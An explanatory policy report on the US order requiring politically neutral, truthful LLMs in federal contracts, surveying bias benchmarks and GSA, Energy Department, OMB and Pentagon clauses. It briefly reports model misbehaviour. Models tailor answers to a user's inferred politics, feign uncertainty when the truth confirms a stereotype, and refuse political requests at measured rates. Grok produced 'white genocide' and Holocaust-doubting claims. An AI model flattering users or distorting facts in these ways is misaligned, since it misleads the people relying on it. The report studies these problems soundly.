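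Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Its main measure, even-handedness, is whether the model gives both sides similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9 percent. The scores are not fully comparable, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without them, and it had found that such prompts can noticeably change the result.

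Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of the even-handedness judgments in a sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs down. Two reasonable graders can therefore apply the same rubric and disagree about whether a vague answer is neutral.

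Anthropic has kept using the test. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that, without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness, up from 94.9 percent for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. Much of the gain came from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position, a welcome improvement that federal offices probably won't notice.

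The same document also has results relevant to truth-seeking. In one benchmark question, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old attend a book club, and the model must say which of them was forgetful. Without more details, the right answer is "unknown", and Mythos 5.1 answered every question of that type correctly. When the text did identify the person, the model's accuracy was 89.9 percent, and it was more likely to claim not to know when the true answer would confirm a stereotype. Section 1 of the order criticizes the suppression of facts of this sort, though the difference was under one percentage point. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. An agency that cares about a model admitting uncertainty might prefer Mythos 5.

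### What independent researchers found

Most outside studies find that LLMs lean left, but the size and even the direction of the lean depend on how researchers ask. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Some of the questions came from Pew surveys that showed how Democrats and Republicans had answered. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models were closer to Democrats 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the researchers added a sentence saying the user was a conservative Republican, that share fell to 14 to 43 percent. A matching sentence for a progressive Democrat raised it less, to 85 to 93 percent.

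Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models were guessing who was asking and adapting to that person. When asked which answer the unidentified questioner wanted, the models chose the Democratic-leaning option 75 percent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that models' self-reports are weak evidence of what drives their answers, and an agency employee who asks a question without revealing their politics will still get the left-leaning default. But the experiment shows that the order is unclear about whether a user who mentions voting Republican and gets a more Republican answer has "prompted" that judgment. Perhaps the user has, but a benefits chatbot that changed its analysis based on a claimant's politics would be hard to call objective.

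Other studies confirm that the measurements are fragile. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire, under 300 combinations of wording, format and other settings, in 14 languages. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the results considerably. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested whether models treat countries differently, which a test limited to American party politics would miss. It gave models legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba rejected the premise for one country in a pair but not the other in 22.3 and 14.2 percent of cases, while the other models did so in at most 2.8 percent.

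According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning. They also found that a small change to the prompt moves many models toward answers that more users trust.

None of this establishes intent. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, DeepSeek-R1 tied with Gemini for the most left-leaning score on the Political Compass Test, although its Chinese developer has no obvious interest in American DEI programs. That suggests a shared cause, such as similar training text, more than a decision at any one company.

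### Whether neutrality can be defined or achieved

Critics object that vendors cannot know what the order prohibits. Figà-Talamanca (2025), in *The US's Action Plan to "Prevent Woke AI"*, complained that the order demands the rejection of DEI without specifying what that would involve in practice. The order also does not define "ideological dogma". *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that people will always contest what counts as political bias or truthfulness, so such criteria let the government use contracts to discipline developers who have progressive goals.

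Disclosure solves part of this problem. A vendor that reveals every deliberate value judgment does not have to guess which ones an official would call ideological, at least under the rule for developers. The instruction to leave vendors latitude also helps companies that act in good faith. But it gives officials discretion too, and the sentence about "dogmas" still offers them little guidance.

A deeper objection is that no model could be neutral, however carefully the government defined the word. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and that declining to take sides tends to favor whichever side is stronger. Training data carries biases, and a model that is balanced on average can still sometimes give a slanted answer. The paper adds that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's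 intent, which is a problem for a rule about what developers *intentionally* encode.

Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose ways to approximate it, including refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views, and labeling a biased answer as biased. Each has drawbacks. Refusals frustrate users, for example, and a long list of viewpoints can overwhelm them. The labeling option resembles the order's exception for judgments that users can readily see. An agency can infer intent from documents, as courts and employers routinely do, and a written instruction to favor one party would be enough evidence.

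The two principles can also conflict, and the order does not rank them. Fisher and colleagues warn that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so a model that gives each camp equal space may have to include worse information. If a user asks whether human activity is warming the climate, a truth-seeking model should clearly answer yes, but a crude notion of neutrality would require it to give both sides equal space. Applying truth-seeking to questions of fact and neutrality to questions of value resolves the climate example, but it works less well for questions that mix the two, such as whether immigration is good for the country.

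Prompt-pair tests have the same weakness. Anthropic's measure gives a higher score to a model that offers similarly strong evidence for both sides, so a model may lose points for accurately describing evidence that favors one side.

### Vendors assessing themselves

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, accepts the aims of OMB's memo but doubts the evidence agencies will receive. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors run their own evaluations and can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. OMB does not prescribe how detailed a model card must be, so a vendor can satisfy the requirement with generalities. Hickok's main example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card. In a later card, xAI acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about countermeasures, and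 the card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

OMB requires each agency to create a process for its own users to report violations, which partly addresses Hickok's criticism that feedback about bad outputs usually reaches only the vendor. The requirement does not cover members of the public who use an agency's chatbot. Hickok also points out that OMB's general AI purchasing memo of April 2025 requires independent evaluation, while the newer memo does not mention it. OMB describes the newer memo as a complement to the older one, so that requirement arguably still applies to LLMs.

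The developers' published tests are more useful than one might conclude from Hickok's argument. Anthropic's test ranked two competitors above its own models, and the company released the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. An agency could run it on the exact product it plans to buy, with the system prompt it plans to use.

An official needs to test a model's factual accuracy separately from its even-handedness, because a model can treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still get history badly wrong. Grok scored 96 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's comparison and almost never refused. Yet the coalition that warned OMB about Grok, which includes Hickok's center, documented it producing claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and casting doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

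## How the principles are written into contracts and enforced

The order binds agencies, so the two principles apply to a vendor only through its contract. Under Section 4(b), every new LLM contract must require compliance with them. The contract must also make the vendor pay decommissioning costs (the costs of taking a model out of service) if the agency terminates it for noncompliance after "a reasonable period to cure". Agencies must add the same terms to existing contracts where this is practicable and the contracts allow it.

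The executive order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) until November 20, 2025, to issue guidance, which it did on December 11. Its memo applies to any LLM solicitation or order that an agency issued after that date, and it gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Agencies should modify existing contracts before exercising any option to extend them. This timing helps the agency because a vendor has the most reason to accept new terms when it wants a renewal.

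If OMB lets the memo lapse in December 2027, section 4(b) and the terms in signed contracts will remain in force.

The OMB memo describes milder enforcement than the order does. It does not mention decommissioning costs, and it describes terminating a contract when the vendor "refuses to take corrective action". Under the order, an agency could also terminate the contract of a vendor that tried to correct its model and failed, which could easily happen because retuning a model does not always remove an unwanted behavior.

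### Why the terms are "material"

The memo tells agencies to identify certain requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". OMB says this is meant to support termination for default, which an agency can use when a vendor fails to perform. An agency can usually end a contract for its own convenience too, but then it normally pays for the work done and some of the vendor's costs of stopping. After a default it owes less, and the vendor has a termination on its record. A vendor can contest the default by arguing that its breach was trivial, but this is harder if the contract describes the requirement as material.

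OMB applies the label "material" to the documents that vendors supply but not expressly to the principles themselves, so a missing model card is a clearer breach than a slanted answer. The passage is headed "Materiality Requirement", but its text says only that agencies "should" use the label.

The label also matters under the False Claims Act, which the memo does not mention. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for federal payment can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim, and private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf. A false statement about compliance creates liability only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government's label is relevant but does not settle the question. If an agency knows about a violation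 and pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

The risk is probably greatest for a vendor that misdescribes its own conduct. If a company tells an agency that its system prompt contains no political instructions, an employee who knows otherwise may have a plausible case. A lawsuit over whether a particular answer was ideological would be much weaker, because the company could honestly have believed its model was neutral.

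### The Energy Department's clause

The Energy Department published a complete contract clause in its Acquisition Letter 2026-05 on May 8, 2026. By default, an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Unlike the order's rule for developers, this test does not depend on intent, so a slant that a model picked up from its training text can be a breach. Most outside studies find that models lean left by default, so a strict reading could exclude many leading products.

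The clause keeps an exception for users who explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but omits the order's exception for judgments that users can readily see. A vendor therefore cannot excuse a slant by publishing the system prompt that produces it.

The Energy Department's clause is more lenient on accuracy than the order. The order requires truthful answers, while the clause has the vendor warrant that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote them. The vendor is responsible for achieving neutrality, but for accuracy it is mainly responsible for its methods. This is an odd choice, since a tester can check a date in a reference book but has nothing similar for neutrality. The word "viewpoint" is also a problem, because a chatbot that says vaccines do not cause autism puts a viewpoint at a disadvantage, even though the accuracy terms favor that answer. A sensible contracting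 officer would not call this a violation, but the clause does not prevent one from doing so.

Vendors must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and check compliance again every year. They must include the clause in subcontracts at every tier. If the department finds a material failure, it can send a written notice giving the vendor a fixed period to correct the problem at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular AI functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations, or terminate the contract.

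The letter covers only purchases in which AI is a "predominant function", whereas OMB's memo also covers LLMs inside larger products. For now, the letter also excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run laboratories such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. The department said that applying the policy to research was complex and promised further guidance.

### GSA's March draft

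The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that the whole government can order from, so its wording affects far more purchases than one department's. It published two drafts of its clause, 552.239-7001, before finalizing it. Most of the clause is about protecting government data, and a small part covers the principles.

GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. It covered AI systems in general and required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that systems followed the principles. It repeated the bans on favoring ideological dogmas, with DEI as the example, and on intentionally encoding partisan judgments. But it left out the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see. A developer that openly published a value judgment could therefore have complied with the order's rule for developers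 but broken GSA's. Omitting the exception for prompted judgments probably mattered less, because a developer whose model writes a partisan speech on request has not necessarily encoded the speech's opinions.

The draft let the government test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to show the vendor. The government could suspend the system until the vendor fixed any problems. A vendor that lost its contract for violating the principles would owe "reasonable decommissioning costs", with no upper limit. The draft did not include the cure period that the order requires.

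The March draft also contained a much-criticized term that does not come from the order. It gave the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Unlike the principles, which concern the content of a model's answers, this term concerned who decides what the government may do with the model. A developer with a neutral chatbot could still have violated it by forbidding some lawful use, such as certain kinds of surveillance. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* noted that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", which had insisted on limits to military use of its model.

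### The June draft and the objections to it

GSA published a rewritten draft on June 17 that applied only when an LLM processed government data. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reported that the draft dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" license and the ban on refusals. The new license covered only the work defined in the contract.

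The same lawyers said the new draft was stricter only on the principles. GSA had deleted "commercial efforts", so a contractor now had to ensure compliance. It had also deleted the reference to DEI. The rule on partisan judgments now listed ways a contractor might introduce them, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. The wording quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) still had no exception for prompted or disclosed judgments.

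Vendors gained some protection against penalties. According to Pullin and colleagues, the government would have to reveal its tests if it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor. The contracting officer would also have to cap decommissioning costs in advance, as a percentage of the contract's value.

GSA received more than 75 comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, whose software platform gives customers access to other companies' models, urged GSA to withdraw the rule and called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) similarly argues that companies that integrate or operate models they did not build generally cannot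 guarantee that those models are neutral.

This objection is strong for a company that only resells access. But an agency often has no contract with the developer, so if its contractor is not responsible for the model, nobody is. An integrator can also address a slanted model, for example by changing its own system prompt or offering a different model.

The June draft also let the government test a model without disclosing its benchmarks in advance, as Pullin and colleagues noted. Secret tests prevent vendors from tuning their models to the questions. But a vendor whose model fails needs to know what went wrong before it can fix the problem, and the draft's disclosure rule would have helped only once the government took action.

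*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent a joint letter listing the principles among their main concerns. These civil-society groups had a different objection from vendors, who feared liability for models they could not control. An analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that officials could use the language to push vendors toward a political agenda.

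### GSA's final clause

GSA issued the final clause in late September as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its published purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the main changes.

GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan judgments. The contractor must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM to respond to factual questions and to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". GSA dropped "historical" from the order's phrase "historical accuracy", which had suited the order's complaint about pictures of the Founding Fathers. As in the order, the LLM must acknowledge uncertainty.

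Neutrality remains in the contract language mainly as something the government can test. The government "reserves the right" to assess an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The word "unsolicited" has much the same effect as the order's exception for prompted judgments, since a user who asks for a socialist critique has solicited it. But the test covers the model's outputs, not the developer's intent. The quoted wording also sets no passing score. An agency that wanted to terminate a contract for cause over a political slant would probably have to argue that the vendor had not made reasonable efforts at accuracy or objectivity.

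The government would not need that argument to stop using the model, because the final clause lets it suspend use "at any time". The June draft allowed suspension until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, so GSA's final clause gives vendors less protection on this point than the draft did.

GSA conceded more to companies on supply chains. Nvidia had argued that obligations should depend on who handles government data, and the final clause requires contractors to pass requirements down only to subcontractors that handle it. The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or makes outputs less truthful. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that a contractor must report a material violation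 within 72 hours.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the "unbiased AI principles" language. She told Will that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the shorter text left less room for political abuse, though officials could still interpret "objectivity" broadly. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that "unsolicited ideological content" could become code for content that officials dislike. The clause still lets the government request documents tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA has deleted its list of those principles.

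The final clause is easier for vendors to follow, but it may not satisfy the order. Section 4(b) requires contract terms under which the LLM complies with both principles, and a promise of reasonable efforts at accuracy meets only part of that requirement. An agency that orders an LLM through a GSA contract must still follow OMB's memo, so it may need to add its own neutrality term.

| Text | Neutrality | Accuracy | Decommissioning costs |
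|---|---|---|---|
| The order, July 2025 | The model must not favor dogmas. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments, unless users prompt them or can readily see them. | The model must answer factual prompts truthfully. | The vendor pays. |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | The contractor makes "commercial efforts" to meet similar rules, without the order's exceptions. | The same "commercial efforts" standard applies. | The vendor pays reasonable costs, with no cap. |
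| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | The system must not systematically favor any viewpoint by default. | The vendor uses reasonably designed processes. | No term. |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | The contractor must ensure neutrality and must not intentionally embed partisan judgments. | The contractor must ensure compliance. | The vendor pays up to a cap that the contracting officer sets. |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | No general duty, but the government can test for "unsolicited ideological content". | The contractor makes "reasonable efforts". | The vendor pays up to 25% of the affected order. |

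### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon issued its procurement guidance on October 20, 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline for updated agency policies. In the memo, procurement official John Tenaglia describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory. Harper reported that the memo comes with three templates: a form for the office that needs the AI to choose its documentation requirements, language telling bidders what to submit, and contract terms.

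Offices can adapt the templates to the risk and context of each purchase, so the Army and the Navy could buy the same chatbot under different neutrality terms. This flexibility makes sense for a department that buys both office assistants and specialized military tools, but vendors may have to check their obligations in each contract.

### Who pays when an agency removes a model

Suppose an agency places a $2 million purchase order for a chatbot, later terminates it for cause because the vendor violated the principles, and spends $700,000 on decommissioning. Under the executive order, the vendor owes the full $700,000. GSA's final clause caps the vendor's share at 25% of the purchase order, or $500,000, so the agency covers the other $200,000. The Energy Department's clause has no decommissioning term, although section 4(b) of the executive order calls for one, so that department would have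 to recover the money through some other remedy.

The cap is 25% of the order's price, while the cost of removal depends more on how deeply the agency has built the model into its work. The penalty is therefore weakest when a vendor charges very little to get its product into government offices. With a $200,000 order and the same $700,000 in costs, the vendor would owe at most $50,000. In 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and the cap on such an order would be 25 cents.

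The order does not define decommissioning costs. The costs of exporting data and disconnecting software presumably count. A vendor would have good grounds to dispute a bill that included the price of a replacement model.

### The enforcement record

The government was not enforcing the order when it broke with Anthropic, because the dispute was not about whether Claude's answers were truthful or neutral. The break is therefore not evidence of how an agency would treat a biased model.

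By early December 2026, GSA's final clause had been in effect for less than seven weeks, which left little time for an agency to test a model, give the vendor a chance to correct it and then terminate the contract. GSA did not plan to add the clause to its main catalog of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, until November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA announced that a September agreement giving governments a 50% discount on ChatGPT usage already incorporates the agency's AI terms and conditions.

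Some enforcement would be hard for the public to see. Agencies normally report terminations for cause in a government database of contractor performance. But there may be no public record when an official rejects a product because of its model card, or when a vendor rewrites a system prompt after a complaint.
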